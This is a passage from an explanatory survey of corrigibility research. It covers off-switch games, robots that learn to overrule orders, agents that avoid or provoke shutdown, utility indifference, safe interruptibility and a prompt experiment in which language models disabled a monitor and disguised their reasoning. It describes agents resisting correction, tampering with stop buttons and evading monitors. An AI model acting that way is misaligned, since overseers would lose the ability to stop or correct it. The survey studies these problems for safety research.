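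Tong's robot can only act or ask, whereas the robot in the Off-Switch Game could also cancel its own plan and so avoid some of these accidents. This choice between two options comes from *The Oversight Game* (2025), a multi-step model in which an agent learns from its rewards when to ask. Those rewards give the agent a reason to defer even without uncertainty about the person's objective.

### Hearing "no" and going ahead

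A robot can misunderstand a person even when she is rational and knows everything relevant. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, drops the assumption that the robot has perfect access to the person's preferences. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice a hotel. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so he is 90% sure she wants it. Booking at once yields 40 on average. Waiting for Alice's answer yields an average of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if her answer is always accurate.

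The gain from asking is so small that a tiny error rate removes it. If Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, waiting yields 40.5 − 41ε, and Rob should book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself about what she wants. The mathematics is the same as for the error-prone person above, but making people more rational wouldn't solve these problems.

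Neth also separates deferring from learning, since a robot can value people's answers without having a reason to be bound by them. If ε is 2%, waiting yields about 39.7, less than booking at once. If Rob could hear the answer and was free to ignore it, he would get 40, because he would book whatever Alice said. After a "no", he would be 84% sure that she didn't want the hotel, but he would still book it, since a wanted booking is worth 45 on average and an unwanted one costs only 5.

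Even the value of learning depends on assumptions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their proof to a theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average. That theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain to update by Bayes' rule. Neth points out that an agent designed to give extra weight to worst cases may prefer not to learn something, because the evidence could mislead it, and that designers might want this kind of caution. Exact Bayesian updating is also too demanding for large problems, so real agents will only approximate it. If an agent allows for any chance of updating wrongly, it will in some situations do better on average by refusing free information. Neth adds that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to such decision rules, so it is unclear how far any of these results apply to those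 models.

One could reply that Rob is right to book, given what he believes. Neth agrees that this is acceptable if Rob's starting beliefs are reasonable. But researchers proposed uncertain agents because they doubted that anyone could write down a person's objective correctly, and writing down the right starting beliefs about that objective is probably just as hard. Neth shows that deference isn't guaranteed but doesn't measure how often it would fail. Even a rare failure could be serious if the action were irreversible. In an example Neth borrows from Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the Off-Switch Game, a machine stops climate change with a plan that permanently turns the sky orange.

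A robot is more willing to wait when it knows the stakes are high. At 0.98 confidence and a possible loss of 20, the coffee robot would wait only for someone who erred less than 4% of the time. If the possible loss were 2,000, it would wait for someone who erred up to about 20% of the time. If the person erred more often than that, it would switch itself off. But a robot that had never considered the larger loss would keep using the 4% limit and would bypass a person who was trying to warn it.

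## Why might an agent obey less as it learns?

The Off-Switch Game covers a single decision, in which a robot has reason to wait for a person if it is unsure enough about their objective. But a household robot receives orders every day, and each one can reduce its uncertainty. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) model a robot that receives a long series of orders. In each round the person orders an action. The robot uses all the orders so far to estimate θ, then takes the action that scores best under its estimate. It can therefore learn from an order without following it, which Neth distinguishes from deference.

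Milli and colleagues track a robot's obedience, which is the probability that it follows the latest order. They also track its autonomy advantage, which is the extra reward it earns, on average, compared with a robot that follows every order.

### Why a learner can beat blind obedience

Suppose someone always wants the mug carried low but mistakenly says "high" in one order out of five. The robot knows how often the person slips, but at first it has no idea which height they want. Its best policy is to follow the majority of the orders so far, or the latest order if there is a tie.

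| Orders received | Robot follows the latest order | Robot carries the mug at the right height | Blindly obedient robot does so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 84% | 90% | 80% |
| 5 | 81% | 94% | 80% |
| 9 | 80% | 98% | 80% |

As the robot learns, it gets better at recognising mistaken orders and overrules more of them. Its obedience settles at 80% because 80% of the orders are right.

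Milli and colleagues prove that if a robot's model is right, choosing the action with the highest expected reward does at least as well on average as following orders, because following the order is always one of its options. The best robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational, since no order then needs overruling. With anyone else, the robot's estimate of the person's preferences approaches their true value, θ, over time, and it eventually follows only the orders that call for the best action.

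When a person makes more mistakes, the learner can eventually gain a larger advantage over blind obedience, but it takes longer to do so. If two orders in five were slips, the learner would be right in 73% of carries after nine orders, which is 13 points better than blind obedience, compared with 18 points in the table. In the long run, its advantage would be 40 points instead of 20.

The model also assumes that θ never changes. If someone orders "low" nine times and then decides they prefer the mug high, the robot will overrule their next eight orders, because a change of mind looks the same as a run of slips.

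### Orders that no known objective would justify

A learning robot can also refuse an order from the start. Milli and colleagues give an example with three actions, each described by two features.

| Action | Features | Reward with weights a and b |
|---|---|---|
| First | (−1, −1) | −(a + b) |
| Second | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Third | (1, 1) | a + b |

The third action is best if a + b is positive, and the first is best if it is negative. The second can tie with the others but never beat them. No objective the robot considers would lead a person to prefer the second action, so the robot treats any order to take it as a mistake, however often the person repeats it.

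A robot that only adds up weighted features can't represent some ordinary preferences. If the features are the mug's height and its distance from the person, each measured from the middle of its range, the second action carries the mug at a medium height and distance, which many people would want. A robot that estimates its situational confidence would at least detect that no preference it can represent explains such an order well.

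Milli and colleagues tested how much an incomplete list of features matters by simulating a robot that chose among ten actions. They drew θ and the features at random and set the person's β at 0.5 (written as 2 in the paper, which uses β for the inverse). With the correct ten features, the robot earned more than a blindly obedient one. When it lacked some features, it obeyed less than it should have and could earn less than if it had followed orders. When it had extra, irrelevant features, it obeyed more than with the correct list and still eventually reached the maximum advantage.

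A robot that lacks a relevant feature can learn to overrule correct orders. Suppose someone orders the mug carried "low" nine times out of ten, and "high" whenever a child is near enough to reach the coffee. To a robot with no feature for children, these look like the orders of a person who always wants the mug low and slips 10% of the time. It learns to overrule the "high" orders and so carries the mug low whenever a child is within reach, whereas a blindly obedient robot would have carried it correctly every time.

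Extra features give the robot more ways to make sense of orders, so it overrules fewer of them. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards too many features. But extra features also make accidents harder to recognise, as with unexplained pushes.

### Giving the first order the benefit of the doubt

How much a robot obeys early on depends on how it turns orders into an estimate. A Bayesian robot starts from prior beliefs, and if these are strong, it may not follow the first order. For example, the earlier robot that was 99% sure the mug was at the right height still believed this after one push.

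Maximum-likelihood estimation ignores the prior and picks the θ that makes the orders so far most probable. After a single order, this is a θ under which the order was the best choice, if any such θ exists. Milli and colleagues prove that when the person is noisily rational, a maximum-likelihood robot follows the first order whenever any robot that acts on an estimate of θ would. (They have to cap the size of the weights, since larger weights always make the order more probable.)

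This kind of estimate also protects the robot from a wrong β. A robot that assumes twice the true β will estimate weights half as large, but it will still rank the actions in the same order. A Bayesian robot lacks this protection because β determines how quickly the orders outweigh its prior.

In the simulations, the maximum-likelihood robot gave orders the benefit of the doubt at first, but it obeyed less and less as they accumulated, until it followed only the best ones.

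### A test for missing features

Milli and colleagues use the first-order result to build a test. The robot obeys its first B orders whatever it has inferred. For each of them, it also calculates what it would have done if that order had been the only one it had ever received. A maximum-likelihood robot follows any first order that some known objective would justify, so a disagreement means that no objective on its list justifies the order. The robot then applies the rule

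if (agreements / B) < 1 − ε, keep obeying; otherwise, act on its own estimate

where ε is a small number that engineers choose. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot earned more than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and did as well when none were.

A ten-order trial can miss rare cases. If the robot can't justify one order in ten, there is a 35% chance that the first ten include no such order.

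A larger weakness is that the test checks each order separately. With one feature and ten actions, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can be best, so a person who also cares about other features would soon order one of the other eight, and the robot would notice. But in the example with the child, the robot chooses only between low and high. For each order, some weight on height would justify it, so the robot passes the test and goes on to overrule the "high" orders. To detect the problem, it would have to notice that the orders vary with something it can't represent.

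Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but that designers should make them err on the side of obedience until then.

### A bug in the reward function

The guarantee that a learner beats blind obedience assumes that the robot's beliefs about θ are right, and that it knows how θ determines the value of each action. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens when a programmer has made a mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for an assistance game.)

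In Carey's games, an agent chooses between a safe plan and a risky one. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There is also a 10% chance that the agent's reward function has a plus sign where it should have a minus sign. The agent doesn't allow for this possibility.

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 1 | 1 |
| Risky plan, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky plan, as the faulty agent calculates it | 2 | 54 |

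The faulty agent prefers the risky plan whatever θ is. Since θ is 1 half the time, there is a 5% chance of losing 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so no way of giving orders makes the game worthwhile. With the best possible orders, the average is −1.05.

Orders can't change which plan the faulty agent prefers. Its reward function rates the risky plan higher whether θ is 0 or 1, so the agent treats an order to take the safe plan as a human error that reveals nothing about θ.

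Adding a stop instruction doesn't help if the agent is free to ignore it. Stopping is worth 0, and the faulty agent expects carrying on to be worth at least 2 for any θ, so it carries on. Carey then hard-codes the agent to stop whenever someone tells it to. The person can now order the safe plan and say "stop" if the agent starts on the risky one. A working agent earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, so the expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

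The hard-coded stop works only if the agent has to pass through the point where the person can stop it. In further games, the agent knows about the stop and can take a route that avoids it. Carey also tries rewarding the agent for letting itself be stopped.

| Hard-coded stop that the agent can avoid | What the faulty agent does when θ = 1 | Can the person come out ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| No payment for stopping | Avoids the stop | No |
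| Large payment for stopping | Stops, but so does a working agent | No, the result is 0 |
| Payment equal to what carrying on would earn, and avoiding the stop has a small cost | Stops | Yes, 0.9 |
| The same payment, but avoiding the stop brings a small gain | Avoids the stop | No |

In the last two rows, whether the stop works depends on a trivial difference. Carey suggests that such a gain is as realistic as a cost, since an agent might find another use for the hardware in its stop button.

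The sizes of the losses are invented, and the original game would be worth playing if the possible loss were below 29. But the faulty agent would ignore the stop instruction whatever the true loss was, because it calculates a gain. Carey argues more broadly that people need a stop button most when something else in the agent has gone wrong, so the button should work even if the prior or the reward function contains errors. Carey would prefer a small, separate module that engineers can verify.

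Carey also shows how a faulty agent can pass the test for missing features. Suppose a robot's software treats two different actions as one and always performs the worse of them. For example, it might record both setting a mug down and dropping it as "release", and always drop the mug. Each time the person orders the robot to set the mug down, the robot records an order to release it, which matches its own prediction. It therefore passes the test and then drops the mugs. If shutting down were one of the confused actions, the robot could ignore that order permanently.

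### When there is nothing left to learn

Carey's agent resists because of a bug. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that even an agent that reasons correctly from its prior may not defer just because it is uncertain about the objective. Arbital's example uses three abstract objectives, but the argument can also be illustrated with kitchen mugs.

A robot is putting mugs in a cupboard. It started out thinking the person was equally likely to want them in the cupboard, on a shelf or in the dishwasher. When the person reaches for the stop button, the robot rules out the cupboard. Suppose putting all the mugs in the right place is worth 100, and the person would get 70 working alone because they are slower.

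| Robot's option | If the shelf is right | If the dishwasher is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the shelf | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Use the dishwasher | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Put half in each | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stop and leave it to the person | 70 | 70 | 70 |

On this list, stopping is best. The robot defers even though it could do the job better than the person if it knew the objective. (If the person could manage only 40, the robot would split the mugs between the two places instead.)

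Arbital then adds another option, in which the robot avoids being stopped, finds out what the person wants and finishes the job. This is worth 100 if the robot can learn what the person wants for certain, and it beats stopping as long as the robot has more than a 70% chance of getting this right. The Off-Switch Game leaves this option out.

Once the robot has learned everything it can about the objective, it has no reason to defer, since the person has no more information that it needs. An agent that can foresee this point also has reason to protect itself beforehand. Arbital concludes that a sufficiently capable agent with an uncertain objective will accept or resist correction as if it already had the objective its learning would eventually lead to. The agent would also resist changes to its learning rules, since they would lead it to a different objective.

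Convincing the agent that it can't learn the objective by watching people wouldn't keep it obedient. The agent defers only because it expects people to do well by the true objective, and if they do, their behaviour reveals that objective. An agent that thought people's behaviour carried no information would have no reason to defer to them. It would average over the objectives it still considered possible and pursue that average as though it were the known objective.

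### What the prior leaves out

In the table, the robot's resistance does the person no harm. Whether they want the mugs on the shelf or in the dishwasher, they end up with 100 instead of 70. Resistance becomes dangerous when the person's objective isn't on the list. For example, the person might reach for the button because a mug has shattered and left glass in the others. The robot would still calculate that finishing the job is worth 100, so it would carry on, and somebody could drink from one of those mugs.

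Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange in which Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree on this question about the prior. Russell defended assistance games against Yudkowsky, whose organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the argument.

Russell first replied that gathering more information is itself an action, which the robot can announce and let the person veto. The Off-Switch Game's theorem implies that it should do so unless it already knows what the person will decide. Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, even if some uncertainty remains, and that it can foresee this point and defend itself in advance. Russell's reply works if the robot can learn something about the objective from a veto. The robot in the kitchen has only the shelf and the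 dishwasher left to consider, and neither would explain a veto on watching for a few more minutes, so it may attribute the veto to human error.

Russell also objected that MIRI's example contains an agent that is completely certain of something terrible. In Astral Codex Ten's version, the agent considers only whether people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. An agent could think this way only if its designers had given every other objective a probability of zero. Yudkowsky thinks any learning rule that anyone can now state will end up far from what people value, even after the agent has seen all the evidence. Russell therefore assumes a prior broad enough to include the truth or something close to it, while Yudkowsky assumes nobody can yet write one.

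Russell suggested that if the agent's best available objective gave people 99.9% of the value of the true one, they would probably still be much better off than on their own. This is true by arithmetic, but a nearly complete list of features doesn't guarantee nearly all of the value. For example, the robot that lacked only a feature for children overruled the orders that mattered most.

In theory, a designer can avoid leaving anything out by giving some probability to every objective that a computer program could express, but no real agent could calculate with such a prior. The agent would also need a rule for what people's behaviour implies about each objective. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this rule can't be worked out from behaviour alone, so an agent could give the true objective some probability and still never identify it.

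If the prior does include the truth and the agent learns well, much of the argument is weaker. The agent would resist being stopped mainly when stopping really was worse for people, and it would misjudge this less often as it became more capable. But greater capability fixes only what the agent itself would count as a mistake. Carey's faulty agent could become far more intelligent and still choose the risky plan, because that choice is correct by its own reward function. Companies may also favour agents that act effectively over agents that know the limits of their knowledge.

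Yudkowsky granted that a rule for learning preferences is probably much simpler than the preferences themselves, so finding one would be progress. But he thought a perfect rule would produce an agent that people never need to stop, rather than one that lets them stop it. If the designers got one line of the rule wrong, the agent wouldn't let them correct it.

Uncertainty about the objective can still be useful for a while. If an agent still has much to learn, its uncertainty gives it a reason to ask and to wait, and designers may be able to improve its prior before that reason disappears. This helps only with things the agent is unsure about. Any capable agent would know that people don't want glass in their coffee, so if one noticed the glass and served the coffee anyway, the problem would not be a lack of uncertainty about human wishes.

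### Errors that have nothing to do with the objective

An agent that knows exactly what people want can still be wrong about the world or bad at its task. For example, its sensors may miss a glass that a person can see. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) therefore calls a goal "settled" only if the agent trusts both the goal and its own competence in pursuing it. An agent with a settled goal sees a person's power to intervene only as a risk of being interrupted. If an agent expects people to catch some of its errors, it has a benefit to weigh against that risk.

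Fully updated deference therefore requires the agent to know the objective completely and to expect to do at least as well without people's help. Even an agent that wants people's information could use it without obeying them, like the assistant that booked the hotel after hearing "no".

Clark adds that an agent with a correct and benevolent goal may still have reason to weaken people's power to stop it. Such a goal rules out destroying the people whose welfare it serves, but not making them less likely to use the stop button, which can be done without hurting anyone. Even if the agent did have to harm the people in charge of the button, the loss might be tiny under a goal that adds up everyone's welfare. If 80 people oversee a system that serves 8 billion, they account for one hundred-millionth of the total, so the agent would achieve more of its goal overall if freedom from interruption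 improved its results by more than that.

This calculation assumes that the goal counts everyone's welfare equally, that only the overseers are harmed and that the agent sees no benefit in being overseen. Clark considers the last assumption the most important. If the agent expects oversight to improve its results, the value of keeping that oversight doesn't shrink as the population grows. Clark also notes that researchers disagree about how often real agents treat their goals as settled.

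### Doubt that does not fade

Another reply to the argument is that a good reasoner never finishes learning. Suppose a robot has watched a household for years, and one day everyone in it looks frightened and rushes to switch the robot off. If the robot's model gives this a probability of one in a billion, the most likely explanation is that the model is missing something. The robot should look for human objectives it hasn't yet considered that fit both the years of ordinary behaviour and the sudden fear.

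On this view, people lose the agent's deference only if they keep making demands without good reason, and nobody should expect unlimited deference. But Bayes' rule only moves probability among the objectives the agent already considers, as in the earlier example of the push that matched nothing the robot knew. Designers would have to add a separate step for proposing new objectives, and the agent would have to prefer a new objective to the easier explanation that the people were confused.

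*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025) restates MIRI's pessimism, reprinting parts of the online resources for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It describes three ways an agent that learns preferences could go wrong: it could remove the machinery that adjusts its preferences, manipulate people into expressing preferences that are easy to satisfy, or work out where its learning will end and ignore anyone who says the process has gone wrong. Commenters on the post objected that the theory models agents as maximisers of a utility function, which describes people, animals and language models poorly. It is therefore uncertain how far the argument applies to a given system, though the problem would still arise in any system that did plan this way.

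According to Arbital, a solution would require the agent to believe that its own conclusions about the objective will be wrong even after it has taken all the evidence into account, including the evidence that it is wrong. Arbital compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in decision theory. A traveller must choose between two cities, and Death, who predicts people's choices extremely well, has said that whichever city the traveller chooses will be the fatal one. The agent would similarly have to believe that any choice its reasoning leads to will be a mistake, except stopping.

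In the kitchen, this belief could take the form of a probability q that the person's real objective isn't on the robot's list. Suppose that finishing the job would then do 200 worth of harm, while stopping would still be worth 70. Finishing is worth

100 × (1 − q) − 200 × q = 100 − 300q

so the robot should stop if q is above 0.1 and it has no way of settling the doubt first.

Ordinary learning reduces this doubt. If a missing objective would cause a surprise in one week out of ten, each uneventful week multiplies the odds that one is missing by 0.9. A robot that starts with q at 0.2 would stop for the person at first. After eight uneventful weeks, q would fall below 0.1 and the robot would finish the job instead, even though nothing in those weeks had shown that the list was complete.

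*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) argues that designers most need to guarantee that an agent still understands, as it learns, that it may be flawed. The post responds to a more hopeful idea from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that an agent with only a rough idea of its overseer's preferences would still know that the overseer wanted it to understand them better, so it would help people correct it. Designers could then start with an agent that was nearly right and improve it through testing.

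The post compares this to testing a cargo ship on a lake. Builders can find and fix leaks there, but no lake produces the stress of an ocean storm on a hull that has been at sea for ten years. An agent that has run large research projects and helped redesign itself may likewise have changed in ways that no early test could reveal. The ten-order trial has the same limitation because it checks the robot before the robot has learned much.

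An engineer can easily give a toy agent a doubt that no evidence will change, for example by fixing q at 0.2. According to the post, this would be far harder in a realistic, general-purpose reasoner, which has to become confident about most things but never about certain parts of its own thinking. Fixing q at 0.2 would also make the robot in the kitchen stop every time somebody pressed the button, even by mistake, so it would lose part of the advantage that Milli and colleagues found in overruling people's errors.

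## How can a stop be made binding without giving the agent a reason to avoid it?

A robot that weighs each stop against its own estimate of the objective will sometimes overrule a correct one. Designers can avoid this by separating compliance from learning. The robot carries out certain interventions at once, whatever it infers about the reason for them, and uses that inference only to decide what to learn.

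In the crowded kitchen, it made sense for the arm to yield to a push that was probably an accident only because ignoring a real correction would have been much worse than yielding. When somebody presses a binding stop button, the arm halts without making this comparison, even if it estimates only a 0.01 chance that its path is wrong. The rule also protects people whose input the arm has wrongly learned to treat as random, because it stops when they press the button even though it learns little from the press.

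### Why obeying the button is not enough

This rule covers only what the robot does after a press, and a robot that plans ahead can act before one. Carey's faulty agent, for example, had a hard-coded stop and took a route that avoided it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. They list five conditions for an agent with a shutdown button:

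- It shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the press.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
- It builds helpers and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
- It otherwise pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues want an agent with no incentive to deceive people or block the shutdown button, rather than one that is penalized for doing so. They argue that a penalized agent would still gain from staying switched on, so the penalties would push it to search for methods that the designers' definition of tampering left out. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. Even if the search found nothing, they think it would be a mistake to build a machine that ran it.

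### What being stopped should be worth

The simplest way to remove the incentive is to give the agent a fixed reward for shutting down after someone presses stop. Suppose delivering the mug is worth 10 to the robot, and there is a 0.3 chance that someone will press stop. The robot can lower that chance to 0.1 by partly blocking the button, or raise it to 0.9 by misbehaving to attract attention. Either kind of tampering makes a completed delivery worth slightly less.

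| Loss in delivery value from tampering | Robot blocks the button if being stopped pays less than | Robot provokes a stop if being stopped pays more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | 10.17 |
| 0.1 | 9.55 | 10.02 |

As tampering gets easier, the safe range for the stopping payoff shrinks towards a single value, 10. A capable robot may find tampering very easy, and the value of carrying on changes as it works, so a fixed payoff will soon be wrong. Setting the payoff too high could be as dangerous as setting it too low, because an agent that can't reach its own button might do deliberate harm to make people press it.

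*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down. If such an AI worked out how to escape human control and reach its own off-button, it would press the button instead of harming anyone. This would also warn people that it had become capable of escaping. One objection is that the AI would manipulate people into shutting it down, but the paper argues that this problem is not so serious.

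### Paying the agent exactly what it would lose

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A capable AI would respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong's alternative is to make the AI indifferent. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent's payoff after a press includes an adjustment:

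payoff if stopped = shutdown payoff + f

f = expected value of carrying on if nobody presses − expected shutdown payoff if somebody does

The agent recalculates f for each action it considers, so it always expects the same value whether it is stopped or carries on. If the robot leaves the button alone, it expects 10 either way. If it blocks the button, which loses it 1, it expects 9 either way. It will therefore not give up any value to change the chance of a press, even if it badly misjudges how likely people are to press the button.

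However, the adjustment also compensates the agent for damage that happens after a stop. Suppose the robot programs a second arm to dry the mugs, and connecting it to the stop button takes effort worth 0.01. The robot will not connect the arm, however much harm the arm could do by failing to stop. Soares and colleagues make the same point about an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site.

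Indifference also gives the agent a reason to get itself stopped. Suppose the coffee is equally likely to be hot, which is worth 10, or cold, which is worth 0. If the robot waits to find out, it expects 5. If it builds a device that presses the stop button whenever the coffee is cold, the coffee is always hot when the button isn't pressed. The value of carrying on rises to 10, and f gives the robot the same amount if it is stopped. The robot now expects 10 either way, so it builds the device. An agent without access to its button might instead commit to doing damage after every disappointing result, so that people would stop it.

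*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a repair called causal indifference. The agent plans both for the case where somebody presses the button and for the case where nobody does, and it treats which case occurs as outside its influence. The device then brings no benefit, because the coffee is hot only half the time when nobody presses. Connecting the second arm loses the robot 0.01 in one case and prevents serious harm in the other, so the robot connects it. But the robot still has no reason to tell people what they need to know to stop it at the right time.

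### A stop that people can use well

Carey and Everitt therefore define a stricter standard, which they call shutdown instructability. It has three parts:

- **Obedience:** the agent and its helpers shut down whenever the person asks.
- **Vigilance:** the agent ensures that the person asks whenever, given what they know, stopping would be better than letting it continue.
- **Caution:** on average, shutting the agent down at any point leaves the person no worse off than a chosen neutral level.

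Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It could steer a conversation so that the user never wants to leave, or open a new window after the user has asked it to stop. The requirement of caution also covers a subtler tactic, in which an agent makes itself indispensable. If the robot holds the mug so that any stop would drop it on a laptop, a sensible person won't press the button and therefore has little control over the robot.

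Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting all three requirements is at least as good for the person, on average, as the neutral level. They contrast it with an agent that manipulates the person and ignores their orders, but has worked out their values well enough to shut down whenever it should. That agent would do equally well until the person's values changed, and it would fail a person who came to care mainly about being obeyed. An obedient agent that keeps the person vigilant continues to serve them after their values change, provided the change doesn't make them less attentive.

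The standard permits some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant person might still prefer to leave it running. A larger problem is that vigilance and caution both depend on what is good for the person. Carey and Everitt's algorithm needs the person's true objective to search for the best behaviour that meets all three requirements. They point out that anyone who had that objective could simply build an agent to pursue it.

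An agent can obey a stop command without knowing the person's values, but it needs a definition of shutting down. For the arm, that could mean holding still with the mug level. For an agent running a building site, stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling everything safely could take days.

### Keeping stops out of the value estimates

An agent that learns by trial and error can come to avoid stops without planning to. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot gets no reward for half its trips, the average reward for a trip is only 0.5, so it learns to stay inside.

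Whether this happens depends on how the robot updates its estimates. Two standard methods differ in one term:

Q-learning: new estimate = reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: new estimate = reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

γ is a discount factor, and both methods move only part of the way to the new estimate at each step. Suppose the arm is about to pass a person who stops it half the time. Continuing is worth 10, halting is worth 0, and γ is 0.9. Q-learning gives the approach a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9 even when the person halts the arm, because it uses the value of the best action, which is still to continue. Sarsa includes the halts in its average, which gives 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If a detour around the person is worth 6, only the arm trained with Sarsa takes it.

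Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, in the long run, it behaves as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and Sarsa lacks it. Sarsa gains it if, after an interruption, the learner updates with the action it would have chosen instead of the one the person imposed. They also show that an idealized agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate can be made safely interruptible. They leave open whether the same is true of methods that adjust a policy directly.

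The proofs require the robot to ignore the button occasionally while it is learning, because if people always stop it in the same place, it never finds out what lies beyond. Under one schedule that satisfies this requirement, a robot would obey 90% of presses in a place on its hundredth visit there and 99% by its ten-thousandth. A designer could demand more obedience early on, but the robot would then explore more slowly. For a robot carrying hot coffee, it would be better to obey every press and give up the guarantee about learning.

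Safe interruptibility also assumes that the reward function is correct, so the robot learns nothing about the objective from being stopped. If people stop the arm because it passes over a laptop, and the reward ignores laptops, the robot will keep choosing that route. It needs a separate process that treats stops as evidence about θ. The robot would then be stopped less often because it had learned to avoid laptops, whereas the Sarsa robot is stopped less often because it avoids the person who stops it.

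### Preferences that ignore how long the agent runs

The philosopher Elliott Thornley instead proposes changing what the agent has preferences about. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the theorem behind this approach. Under six assumptions about how an agent chooses, it will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects without a press, and try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one. An exactly indifferent agent would do neither, but one extra mug delivered in either case would be enough to give it a preference.

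Thornley's agents have preferences only between histories of the same length. An agent might prefer delivering three mugs in ten minutes to delivering two, and twenty mugs in an hour to nineteen, but have no preference between any ten-minute history and any one-hour history. Adding a mug to one of those histories doesn't create a preference, whereas it would if the agent were indifferent between them.

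Suppose the robot will run for either ten minutes or an hour, depending on whether someone presses stop. Blocking the button makes the longer run much more likely but takes as long as delivering one mug.

| | Mugs delivered if it runs for ten minutes | Mugs delivered if it runs for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 3 | 20 |
| Block the button | 2 | 19 |

Leaving the button alone is better at either length. The robot gives no weight to making the hour more likely, so it has no reason to block the button. The comparison doesn't depend on its estimate of how people behave.

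The main objection is that running for longer is often useful. Thorstad describes a grid game in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind to collect coins. In one example, the game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. Ordinary learning agents tend to press the button and collect more coins, while Cullen and colleagues' agents choose randomly between the short game and the long one. Their agents score well on the researchers' measure of usefulness only because it compares each run with the best possible run of the same length. Designers could make the loss from choosing randomly as large as they liked by adding coins that the agent can reach only in the longer game.

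Some of this loss is unavoidable, since an agent that valued extra time would have a reason to protect it. But a household robot with these preferences might also have no reason to recharge its battery to finish the washing-up. Hudson (2026) further objects in *Corrigibility Transformation* that, because the agents ignore how likely they are to run for any given length of time, they can plan as though they were certain to survive a shutdown command, even when the chance is tiny.

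### Rewarding the agent as though it had refused

Hudson proposes a way to convert almost any goal into one that accepts shutdown and other changes. The agent first gets the option to refuse a stop at no cost, which makes every other way of preventing stops pointless. Its new goal then scores each action by how well the original goal would do if the agent refused all stops. It adds a small bonus, δ, for accepting them:

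new reward = value of the action under the original goal if the agent refuses stops + δ if it accepts them

Suppose delivering the mug is worth 10, blocking the button first subtracts 1 from that, the chance of a stop is 50%, and δ is 0.1.

| Robot's plan | Original goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the mug and refuse any stop | 10 | 10 |
| Deliver the mug and accept any stop | 5 | 10.1 |
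| Block the button, then deliver and refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Block the button, then deliver and accept | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the new goal, the best plan is to go straight to the table and stop if asked. The agent receives its whole reward when it chooses an action, before the action takes effect, and gives no weight to anything later, so it has no future reward to protect. A large bonus for being stopped would give it a reason to provoke stops, but δ depends only on its willingness to accept them.

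Hudson tested the method in two small grid worlds. In the first, the agent could receive shutdown signals through an authorised channel and an unauthorised one, and was supposed to disable only the unauthorised one. The transformed agent usually did so, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. In the second, agents earned rewards for picking both ripe and unripe fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision gave them a new goal that excluded unripe fruit. An agent with a large reward for being updated did about as well overall as the transformed one, but it often passed over ripe fruit beside it to pick supervised unripe fruit and trigger the update.

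A third experiment used prompts instead of training. Hudson gave three language models (Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo) coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed that they intended to cheat.

| | Told to pass the tests and able to disable the monitor | Given the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled the monitor | 73.4% | 1.0% |
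| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 17.3% | 0.1% |
| Cheated | 87.0% | 92.2% |

The models became far more willing to accept shutdown but no more honest about the task. The method is designed to work this way, since it leaves the original goal alone so that people can correct it. But this also means an agent can do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop.

The guarantee holds only if blocking the button has some downside for the agent, because the new goal doesn't rule out tampering that has none. The original goal also must not include its own preservation as an end in itself. Hudson extends the method to helpers by penalizing any action that creates an agent without the same property, but this requires a list of such actions. Whoever controls the authorised channel can also change the agent's goal for the worse.

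### Making stops cheap and tampering expensive

If designers can't remove the incentive to avoid stops, they can try to make avoidance a bad bargain. Clark, whose settled agents see oversight only as interference, gives the price of human override as

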